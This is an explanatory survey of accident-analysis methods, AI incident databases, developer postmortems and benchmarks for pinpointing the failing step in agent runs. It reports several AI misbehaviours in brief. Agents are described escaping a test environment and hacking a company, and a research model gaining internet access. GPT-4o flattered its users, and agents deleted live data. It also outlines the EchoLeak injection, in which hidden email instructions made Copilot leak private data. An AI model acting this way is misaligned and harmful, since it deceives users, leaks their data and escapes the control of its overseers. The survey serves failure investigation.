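### Why-Because Analysis

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin devised Why-Because Analysis, which starts from the harm and works backwards. The analyst lists the immediate factors behind the harm and applies the but-for test to each, then checks whether the factors together were enough to produce the harm and adds any that are missing. The analyst repeats these steps for each factor, treating it as the effect to be explained, until the evidence runs out or the remaining facts need no further explanation.

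The result is a diagram of causes and effects with no time axis. Its entries can be events, lasting states or things that did not happen, such as "nobody restored the old permissions". If a path of arrows leads from one event to another, the first must have come earlier, because a cause cannot follow its effect. If no path connects them, the diagram does not show which came first.

Like Lamport's happened-before relation, the diagram leaves some pairs of events unordered. But happened-before is based on recorded steps and messages, while each arrow in Why-Because Analysis depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Sometimes that judgement already assumes the order in question. In the storage incident, the analyst has to ask whether the agent would still have had wider permissions if it had not misread its instruction. It would have on the supplier's account, but not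 on the company's. To decide, the analyst must know who requested the change, and the STEP chart had already shown that this fact was missing.

An analyst who lacks evidence for a factor can include it as a labelled assumption. In a formal version of the method, the analyst proves in a system of logic that the listed factors explain the harm. According to *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, mathematical methods like this one provide objective rules for checking an analysis, though people without mathematical training may struggle to judge the result. A proof can be valid even if one of its premises puts the permission change at the wrong time, because validity only means that the conclusion follows from the premises.

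Investigators can combine the methods. Zotov used MES to establish what happened on the Ansett flight and Why-Because Analysis to establish why. For example, the captain had flown that approach only once before. This may help to explain later decisions, but it could not go on an MES chart because it is not an action.

### Whether a chain of events is the right model

Some safety researchers reject the idea that an accident is a chain of events. *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident*, a study of a Zhengzhou metro accident during a severe rainstorm, summarises their objection. Investigators who look for a chain tend to treat its first event as the root cause, blame the operator and miss faults in the system as a whole. In a complex system, the harm may come from interactions between components, and there may be no root cause.

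Two well-known alternatives follow from this objection. In Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), safety is a problem of control. The analyst asks who or what was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, what information they had, and why their control was inadequate. In the company's version of the storage incident, an automatic rule granted the agent's request for access. A STAMP analyst would ask why nobody had limited what the rule could grant, and whether anyone could see what it was granting.

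Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from the functions that people and machines perform in everyday work. The analyst looks for ways in which small variations in these functions can combine. For example, an agent might repeat a request slightly more often than usual while an approval rule responds slightly faster and a busy monitor skips a few signals. Together these variations could let a large deletion go unnoticed, and the analyst would find no first failure because every component stayed within its normal range.

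This is a serious objection to reports that name the first failure as *the* cause, but a much weaker one to establishing the order of events. The FRAM explanation is partly about timing, since it holds only if the repeated requests, the fast approvals and the skipped signals overlapped. If the monitor skipped its signals an hour after the deletion, the explanation is wrong, and the investigator needs a timeline to find that out.

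Guidance on systemic methods reflects this need. In AcciMap, another of these methods, the analyst maps how decisions at different levels, from equipment operators up to government, contributed to an accident. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* lists ten steps from the latest AcciMap guidelines. The analyst maps the flow of events in the fifth step and identifies contributing factors only after that.

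Herrera and Woltjer (2010), in *Comparing a multi-linear (STEP) and systemic (FRAM) method for accident analysis*, applied both methods to the same case. They found that STEP helped to show what happened, who was involved and when. FRAM helped explain how and why it happened, by describing how functions depended on each other and how their variations combined. On this evidence, replacing STEP with FRAM would lose information about timing, and using STEP alone would leave some interactions unexplained. The researchers analysed only one case and did so themselves, so the study cannot show whether other analysts would get similar results.

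The systemic objection is stronger when an accident has no clear beginning. An MES analyst starts with the first disturbance of a stable situation, but there may never have been one. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* gives the example of NASA's failed 1998 Mars missions, during which the relationship between the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and its contractor kept changing. An analyst could put individual decisions in order but not show that the trouble began with any one of them.

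Most incidents may not need methods like FRAM and STAMP. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on developments in accident investigation methods* recommends them for systems whose parts depend closely on each other and whose workings are hard to describe fully. It places the nuclear industry in that group but finds that most incidents the industry investigates are simpler and suit simpler methods.

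### Whether analysts find the same causes

The choice of method may influence what investigators look for, and therefore what they find. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel made this argument in 2009 after examining eight investigation manuals. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents result from several chains of causes that combine. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions in their manual, a principle they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". However, they did not test whether investigators given different manuals would reach different findings about the same accident.

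A later comparison supports them. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The causes identified in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. Between the methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. Different people carried out the analyses, which may account for some of the difference between methods. But the analyses that shared a method were also done by different people, and their overlap was much higher.

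Even when they use the same method, analysts often disagree about causes. Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, tested PRISMA, a method in which analysts draw a tree of causes and then sort the root causes into fixed categories. Experienced analysts had already examined 300 incident reports from 30 hospital units, and the researchers had these reports analysed again. For half of the reports, they compared the two descriptions of root causes, which agreed in 54% of cases, partly agreed in 17% and did not agree in 29%.

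Smits and colleagues found that analysts agreed more on the categories of causes than on the number of root causes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when analysts agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.71 for the broadest categories, 0.63 for the narrowest, and 0.46 for the number of root causes. Two analysts may therefore put a cause in the same category without having found the same set of causes.

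Ahmadi, Mortazavi and colleagues (2019), in *Validity and consistency assessment of accident analysis methods in the petroleum industry*, also found that methods with predefined causes and a logic tree tended to do better than others. Ten trained assessors analysed two real accidents with six methods, and the best average consistency for a single method was about 70%.

But analysts can agree because they share an assumption that the evidence does not support. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* describes a small study in which McElroy asked two people trained in incident analysis to apply PRISMA to one short aviation report each. McElroy had already analysed both reports. For the first, about a helicopter taking off from a partly fogged-in airport, McElroy and the participant chose six categories between them and agreed on only two. One of those two was pressure from management, although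 the report contained no explicit sign of it. Two participants are far too few to estimate how often analysts agree on something the evidence does not support.

### Whether they draw the same links

The most detailed study, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), also measured whether analysts agreed with their own earlier analyses. Thirty safety practitioners learned three systemic methods and used each to analyse the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber automated car killed a pedestrian. Four weeks later, they repeated the training and the analyses. The researchers compared each person's first and second analyses, and compared the second analyses of ten of the more experienced participants with each other.

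The methods were AcciMap, CAST (STAMP's technique for analysing accidents), and AcciNet, a newer method based on a network of tasks. The researchers supplied a list of contributing factors, so participants did not have to find them. With AcciMap, participants assigned 37 factors to eight levels of the system and then drew links between the factors. With the other two methods, they assigned each factor to a part of the system and then classified the type of failure.

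The table gives the hit rate for each task. If 36 of the 100 links in one analysis also appear in the analysis it is compared with, the hit rate is 0.36. The researchers considered a rate above 0.8 acceptable.

| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: assign factors to levels | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: draw links between factors | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| STAMP-CAST: assign factors | 0.66 | 0.61 |
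| STAMP-CAST: classify failures | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| AcciNet: assign factors | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet: classify failures | 0.56 | 0.44 |

None of the rates reached 0.8, and the lowest were for links. On average, an analyst's first chart contained little more than a third of the links they drew a month later from the same account of the accident. When one analyst's chart was compared with another's, the figure was typically about a quarter.

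Still, the analysts agreed on links more often than they would have by chance. When one analyst had drawn a link, the chance that another had drawn it too was 27%, compared with about 8% when the first had left it out. Participants had just an hour for each analysis, and most had little or no experience with the methods, so a professional team with months to work might do better. But the researchers had already selected the factors, and in a real investigation analysts could disagree about those too.

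The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the left covers all 30 participants and mostly gives averages, while the right covers only the ten and gives medians. This may be why different analysts seem to agree with each other about STAMP-CAST classifications more than the same analyst agrees with their own over time.

An earlier study by Igene, Johnson and Long, which *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises, had three teams analyse a healthcare case with AcciMap. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links, so the second team drew at least 16 that the first did not. The teams were more consistent about factors close to the physical events than about organisational ones.

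### Agreement about order

These studies measured agreement about causes, categories and links, and none compared the order in which analysts placed events. A causal link implies an order, so the AcciMap results are a reason for concern. But two analysts can disagree about whether a failed backup contributed to the loss of records and still agree that it failed at 02:00. They can also draw the same causal link while relying on incompatible times for the events.

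The methods designed to establish a timeline have had even less testing. The main evidence for STEP is a set of opinions. In *Assessment of accident investigation methods for wildland firefighting incidents*, Munson (2000) used STEP, fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to produce an accident) and barrier analysis to analyse a 1994 Colorado wildfire that killed 14 people. Experienced firefighters then rated the results against six criteria, including whether each method was comprehensive and consistent. STEP scored 52 out of 60, fault trees 51 and barrier analysis 42. The firefighters did not use the methods themselves, so the scores don't measure whether two of them would have built the same chart. According to *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, there are few guarantees that different investigators would get the same results with event-based methods, or that one investigator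 could later reproduce the details.

Researchers have therefore hardly measured how far investigators agree about the order of events, apart from work on AI agents in which people choose the single step where a run went wrong. The measurement itself would be simple. Several analysts would receive the same records and put the same events in order, and a researcher would compare their answers pair by pair. One standard measure is Kendall's tau:

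τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 when two lists match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for lists in random order. The supplier's and the company's reports on the storage incident disagree on the order of five of the ten pairs of events, so τ = (5 − 5)/10 = 0. Their sequences agree no better than two random lists would on average, although both fit the surviving records.

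Even a high score would not show that the reports have the order right. The original records establish the order of only two of the ten pairs. Both reports order those two correctly, but each also states an order for the other eight. If the company had copied the supplier's sequence, τ would rise to 1 with no better evidence for those eight pairs.

A fairer test would let analysts answer "earlier", "later" or "undetermined" for each pair. Researchers could use an incident whose true order was known from synchronised recorders, and withhold some of those recordings from the analysts. They could then count the pairs that analysts put in the wrong order and the pairs they ordered without enough evidence. If different groups used STEP, an events and causal factors chart or an ordinary written timeline, the results would also show whether either of the first two methods improves on the timeline.

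## What AI incident databases and developers' reports record

Anyone who wants to know whether one kind of AI failure usually comes before another will probably start with a public incident database. Four of these cover AI in general, and they depend mostly on news articles.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) goes back to 2018. Its founder wanted AI companies to have a shared record of failures like aviation's (McGregor, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). Members of the public submit articles about harm or near harm involving an AI system, and editors group articles about the same event into one incident. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

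MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID. A language model processes the AIID's articles and classifies each incident by cause, type of risk and severity. In March 2026 the tracker covered 1,366 incidents and 5,499 articles, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software compiles nearly all of it. A news service groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident, if an AI system led to actual harm, or a hazard, if one plausibly could. Another model writes the title, summary and other fields from three of the articles. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that nobody independently verifies what the articles say.

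The AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 1,478 of the repository's entries.

| Database | How entries arrive | Size in 2026 | Information about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions, which editors review | Incident numbers up to 1,618 (July) | One incident date, plus the publication date of each article |
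| MIT tracker | A language model reclassifies AIID incidents | 1,366 incidents (March) | Whether the incident arose before or after deployment |
| OECD monitor | Language models process news articles | About 18,712 incidents and hazards (early November) | One date |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions and manual research | At least 1,478 entries (March) | When the incident happened or escalated |

The other fields mostly cover the type of harm, the industry, the country, and the organisations and people involved. They make it easy to find, for example, every deepfake scam in Canada, but they do not record the order of events within an incident.

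### One date for four times

The OECD monitor has an entry dated October 30, 2026, about a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The extension reached up to 5,000 users through the marketplace of the code editor Cursor and installed backdoors that let intruders into their computers. Cursor removed it and told users to secure their systems.

The table compares the entry with the four times of a failure.

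| Time | In this incident | What the entry establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | Someone uploads the tampered extension | No date |
| Fault activated | The extension first opens a backdoor | No date |
| Effect on users | An intruder first gets in or takes data | No date |
| Problem detected | Someone notices the tampering | Probably no later than October 30 |

October 30 is probably the date of the news coverage. Another entry with the same date concerns a Canadian football coach who used AI to make abusive images of players. Police had arrested the coach in 2025.

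Some of the order is clear without timestamps. The extension had to be in the marketplace before anyone could download it, and on a computer before it could open a backdoor there. But the entry does not establish whether intruders took data before anyone noticed the tampering. If they did, faster detection might have prevented some of the theft. If they began only after the news was out, a faster warning to users would have mattered more.

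Dates in the AI Incident Database (AIID) are closer to the events, since editors try to record when each incident occurred. The database also has a page showing how long each incident took to reach the press. Its dates are not always right, though. Incident 1546 concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. It is dated February 3, 2023, but the earthquake struck on February 6. At least three of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 have no date.

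For some incidents, no single date would be correct. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The incident's end is also unclear, because many children went into foster care and the harm to their families continued.

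MIT's timing category is too coarse to show the order of failures within an incident. MIT places only 2% of incidents before deployment, but the category applies to each incident as a whole. It can therefore miss a bad training decision made before a model's release if all the harm came afterwards.

Another problem with the OECD monitor is that it settles most of an entry early. It adds articles for four days after an event, and later ones are likely to end up in a separate entry. The summary normally dates from the entry's creation. Technical explanations often take weeks, so an OECD entry tends to preserve the order of events as journalists first understood it.

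Automatic grouping can also combine separate events or split one event across several entries. One OECD entry, dated September 4, 2026, describes OpenAI agents that escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also covers an unrelated copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Two other entries, dated October 30, both cover the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the first, AI tools helped the hackers find vulnerabilities and launder the money, but according to the second, the theft involved no AI. An analyst who counted only the first would include an AI failure that may never have occurred.

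### Facts that editors cannot obtain

Better editing would correct many of these errors, but not all. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can recover. A company may know which version of a model it was running and decline to say. But if its logs never recorded the model's inputs, or someone destroyed the logs, even the company cannot find out what the inputs were. A law requiring companies to report incidents would help editors get the first kind of fact but not the second.

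Paeth and colleagues say causation may be impossible to establish, because the but-for test depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no record can show directly. They argue that editors should state their uncertainty instead of waiting to resolve it. In one of the AIID's classification schemes, editors do this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Editors had applied the scheme to 188 of more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote.

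The AIID's editors have also tried to obtain explanations from the companies. Since 2023 they have tagged articles that contain an official response from whoever built or deployed the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents then in the database and their 4,743 articles. It found the tag on 163 articles, covering 48 incidents, but 97% of those articles did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, and others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist.

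Only five were official statements that a company had made on its own initiative. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and a report from a security company whose robot had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues found that these statements promised improvement but gave no details of what the companies had learned. An explanation enters the database only if someone submits it, so the count does not prove that developers rarely explain their failures.

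An official investigation can greatly increase what is known about an incident. Richards and colleagues cite Carl Macrae's study of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, the Uber crash in Arizona that safety practitioners analysed in the AcciMap experiment. Because it was a transport accident, regulators had investigated it and published their findings, which allowed Macrae to identify 24 separate sources of risk. Most incidents in the AIID have had no such investigation.

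Ezell and colleagues found that the AIID and the OECD monitor do not contain AI agents' activity logs, details of the system or information about the tools an agent used. Without these, a database can record that an agent leaked a document, but seldom what the agent read, decided and did beforehand.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the problem. Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and files. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could hide instructions in an email, and that Copilot would follow them and send private data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

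Public descriptions support part of the sequence: the email arrives, Copilot retrieves it, and the data leaks. Ezell and colleagues describe the attack as needing no interaction from the user. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise account, in which the user did not have to click on the email, but Copilot retrieved it only while handling a request from the user. The user's request therefore belongs between the email's arrival and the leak.

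What happened inside Copilot between retrieval and leak is much less clear. According to Ezell and colleagues, Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or it may have identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. In the second case, but not the first, a warning sign would have come before the leak, and a safeguard might have used it to stop Copilot. An investigator would need the trace, including any written reasoning, to tell which happened. To judge whether the repair was adequate, they would also need documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the change.

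### Why harmless runs are needed

If a database had a complete trace and accurate clocks for every incident, it could show how often one failure came before another in those incidents. It still could not show whether that order was dangerous, because it would contain almost no runs that ended well.

Agents often change their plans after an error message from one of their tools, whether or not the run goes on to cause harm. If an analyst found this order of events in 80 of 100 incidents, and also in 80 of 100 harmless runs of the same agent on similar tasks, the order would not help predict harm.

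The table applies this to a company whose agent has completed 10,000 runs, 100 of which caused harm. In every row, A came before B in 80 of the harmful runs, and the rows differ only in the harmless runs.

| Harmless runs in which A came before B | Harm rate when A came before B | Harm rate in all other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 8,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| 20% | 80 of 2,060 (3.9%) | 20 of 7,940 (0.25%) |
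| 95% | 80 of 9,485 (0.84%) | 20 of 515 (3.9%) |

The order of failures is a useful warning in the second row but mildly reassuring in the third, where the company should worry more about runs without that order. An incident database would look the same in all three rows.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Seeing A before B multiplies the odds of harm by

(share of harmful runs with A before B) / (share of harmless runs with A before B).

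The factor is 0.8/0.8 = 1 in the first row and 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the second. In the second row, the odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, which gives the 3.9% in the table. An analyst can estimate this factor from a sample of each kind of run without knowing how common harm is. To turn it into a harm rate, the analyst also needs the total number of runs.

Small samples can hide a modest effect. If A comes before B in 80 of 100 incidents and 80 of 100 harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about 11 percentage points in either direction. The harmless runs must also be comparable to the incidents. If they came from easier tasks with fewer errors, A before B would look dangerous even if it only reflected the difficulty of the tasks.

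Databases contain some cases without actual harm, such as the AIID's near misses and the OECD's hazards, but these are events that someone thought worth reporting, so they cannot replace a sample of ordinary runs. Kumar and colleagues make this clear about their own registry of 487 records of failures and vulnerabilities involving AI agents and similar systems. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved actual harm. Many of the others describe weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated, such as EchoLeak, where nobody had documented harm to a customer.

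Actual harm appears in 54% of the registry's records about fully autonomous systems but only 8% of those about systems that ask a person for approval. Kumar and colleagues do not accept this difference as evidence that requiring approval prevents harm, because the records reached the registry in different ways. The fully autonomous group contains 33 records of attacks or accidents in the field, while the group with approval contains only two.

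The databases miss incidents that never reach the press and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched older local coverage for more, which produced a cluster of incidents in the AIID. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Selective coverage could also distort how often particular sequences of failures appear. If journalists prefer stories in which an agent ignored a warning, the database will contain too many incidents in which a warning came first.

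### What the databases do well

McGregor wanted to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes, and for that it is often enough to know that a mistake has happened. For example, a hospital considering an AI tool for predicting sepsis can learn from the AIID that one such tool made far more errors in use than its developer had advertised. The hospital can then ask its own supplier the right questions, even without knowing what went wrong first. The founders of these databases did not set out to reconstruct the order in which things went wrong.

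Databases can also show which kinds of harm are attracting attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks which ones gain or lose coverage. A rough date and a description of the harm are enough for this. Trends in harm itself are harder to measure. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a rising count may reflect more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. They propose estimating use separately and giving no answer when the data are too weak.

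Records of real failures can also show what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of how agents respond to hidden malicious instructions. Every InjecAgent test involves an attacker, so the set doesn't cover the 92 failures in the registry that occurred without one.

A single good record can refute a claim that one event always comes before another, even if the database is unrepresentative. For example, one documented deletion of live data by an agent whose permissions had never changed would refute the claim that agents delete live data only after receiving wider permissions.

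Databases can also help decide which incidents deserve a proper investigation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency that would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents, as investigative boards do in transport. Until such an agency exists, developers usually hold the most detailed evidence.

### OpenAI and the flattering model

Developers can consult deployment records, test results and internal logs that news editors don't see, but they also have reasons to keep quiet. McGregor explains that a plaintiff's lawyer would look for exactly this kind of evidence, a detailed written account of how a product caused harm, so the companies that understand a failure best may be the most reluctant to document it. Two developers' accounts from 2025 show how much they can establish about a failure and how much they may still have to infer.

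OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29, 2025, and a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, three days later. Both concern an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. That night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

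The longer account also describes what happened before the release. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in trials with a small group of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it went ahead with the release. The testers' doubts therefore came before the decision, which suggests that giving them more weight might have stopped the update. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for these events, since the underlying records are not public.

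Why the model became flattering is much less certain. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers to which users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. But in the wording that Ezell and colleagues quote, the changes only "may have played a part".

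OpenAI can be confident that the update preceded the flattery, but the order of events can't show which change was responsible, because all the changes reached users in the same update. OpenAI would have to run experiments to separate their effects. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, and the old model has none of them while the released model has all three, so OpenAI would need to train six more versions to test every combination. It also mentioned other changes, and each one would double the number of combinations.

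### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* after users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | First affected answers | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | Another change made it worse on August 29; Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 |
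| Wrongly configured servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | August 25 | Anthropic reversed the configuration on September 2 |
| A bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes excluded the most likely next word | August 25 | Anthropic began reversing the change that had exposed the bug on September 4 |

The published dates show that the routing fault began 20 days before the other two and that all three overlapped from August 25 until September 2. At first the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, more than three weeks after the fault began, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong place. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, so most of the damage from the routing fault came after that change.

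Two of the faults began on the same day, so the dates alone do not show which came first. The order did not matter for the repairs, because neither fault depended on the other and Anthropic had to correct each one separately.

The compiler bug is harder to place in the sequence. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround unintentionally hid this bug too. Engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The compiler bug may be the oldest of the three faults, but that is an inference about when it entered the code. According to deployment records, it became active after the routing fault.

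Anthropic also had to infer how far some of the faults had spread. It confirmed that the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it rolled back the change as a precaution. For many individual complaints, it could not tell which fault was the cause, because symptoms differed between models and platforms and privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

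The complaints alone would have suggested that the trouble began about three weeks later than it did. Anthropic could not distinguish the early ones from the usual variation in feedback, and complaints became frequent only in late August. Someone working from news articles could easily have made the same mistake.

Anthropic could trace its failures further than OpenAI could, mainly because Anthropic was dealing with code bugs and OpenAI with training changes. Engineers can run code with and without a bug and compare the results within hours, but they may have to retrain a model to find out what one training change did.

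### Accounts from 2026

Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion shows that the access token and the old interface were in place before the agent used them. It explains less about why the agent chose to delete anything.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concerns a more serious event. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This establishes that the access came before the pause, but not which safeguard failed first or how long the model had access before anyone noticed.

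## Finding the decisive step in a failed AI agent run

Investigators of blackouts and air crashes spend much of their effort working out which event came first. With an AI agent, the order is often clear from the trace. A single program usually runs the agent and records each step as it finishes, so the entries are in the right order even if the clock is wrong. Failed agent runs therefore let researchers test, as few accidents do, whether people who know the order of every step can tell which one caused the failure.

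Researchers use the term failure attribution for naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. That step is called the decisive step. Many of the runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. One might plan, another search the web and a third write code. Researchers compare attribution methods using benchmarks, which are collections of failed runs, each labeled with the answer the benchmark's makers consider right.

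### Three definitions of the decisive step

Researchers define "decisive" in different ways, and which step they label depends on the definition. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the first error, meaning the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return, the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. Let *P*ₜ be the trace up to and including step *t*, and let *C* be a continuation, meaning a way the run could have gone on from there. Ω is 1 if the completed run succeeds and 0 if it fails. In slightly simplified notation, the decisive step is

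*d* = min { *t* : Ω(*P*ₜ + *C*) = 0 for every feasible continuation *C* of *P*ₜ }.

Another approach looks for rescuing steps. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps everything before a step fixed, replaces the action at that step with a correct one, and lets the run continue. If the run then succeeds, that step is a rescuing step. A run can have several, and *ReCast* uses the earliest as the label.

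These definitions can give different answers for the same trace. Suppose an agent must delete expired test data and leave the customer records alone. The test data is in folder A, the customer records are in folder B, and there is no backup. The agent normally follows a checking program's advice.

| Step | What happens | Result if only this step had been correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent guesses that the test data is in folder B | Failure: the checker would still have directed it to folder B |
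| 2 | The checker consults an outdated index and confirms folder B | Success |
| 3 | The agent moves folder B to the recycle bin | Success |
| 4 | The agent empties the bin | Failure: the agent would have finished with the test data still in folder A |
| 5 | The agent reports that it has finished | Failure: the records are already gone |

The first error is step 1. The point of no return is step 4, because until then the agent could have restored folder B and deleted folder A. The rescuing steps are 2 and 3. Nobody disputes the order of events, but each definition suggests a different repair. The company could tell the agent to look inside a folder before naming it, update the index, or delay permanent deletions as Railway did after the PocketOS incident.

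Under the but-for test, step 1 is not the decisive step, because the run would have failed without it. A reader of the trace might still choose it because it is the first visible mistake.

Chen and colleagues also describe their definition in words, but the description does not quite match the formula. If one agent invents a fact and another has the job of checking it, they attribute the failure to the missed check, because the system could have recovered until then. In the folder example, that would be step 2, but the formula gives step 4 because the customer records were still in the bin after the check.

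The formula also depends on which continuations count as feasible. An agent that has gone wrong usually has a small chance of noticing and starting again. If that chance counts, failure becomes inevitable only when the agent submits its answer or does something irreversible, which would often be late in the run. Yet in two of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the labelled steps cluster near the start. Their annotators were probably judging what the system would realistically have done, which the trace does not record.

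Most labels of the decisive step come from people or language models reading a finished trace, even when the definition depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that such a label cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it. The paper cites an earlier study of failed runs in which verification failures also appeared frequently in successful runs.

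### From Who&When to the scores of 2026

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Software assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and people designed it in the other 58. Human experts read the runs, chose one agent and one step for each, and settled uncertain cases by discussion, so each run has a single label even where the experts were unsure at first.

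The best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier because a run has fewer agents than steps. If an agent acts ten times, a method can pick the wrong one of those ten steps and still get the agent right.

Newer models do much better. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52.4% of the software-assembled runs, which average 9 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the human-designed runs, which average 29 steps, with 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so 39.3% would mean 11 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. Finding the right step is still harder than finding the right agent. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the human-designed runs and the right step in 35.7%.

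A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, may also contain more information about the failure than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the labelled step from these activations. For a small model, Qwen 7B, a classifier found the step in eight of the 28 human-designed runs (28.6%), while the best of three ways of asking the model found it in two (7.1%).

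Finding the decisive step in Who&When's runs is difficult partly because the benchmark records each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs and included each agent's inputs and instructions as well as the system's design.

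With this fuller record, their best method that did not rerun anything found the labelled step in 30.3% of runs and the labelled agent in 65.9%. With only the outputs, the figures fell to about 17% and 54%. A list of outputs shows the order in which agents acted but not what information each one had at the time. If an agent that writes code uses the wrong exchange rate, its input would show whether another agent supplied the wrong rate or the coding agent misread the right one. The sequence of outputs could be the same in both cases.

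Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised its accuracy at identifying the labelled step only to 33.3%. The step's position in the run mattered more. For one of the systems, Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% when the labelled step fell in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because early planning mistakes show their effects only later. But a method that tends to name late steps would produce the same pattern.

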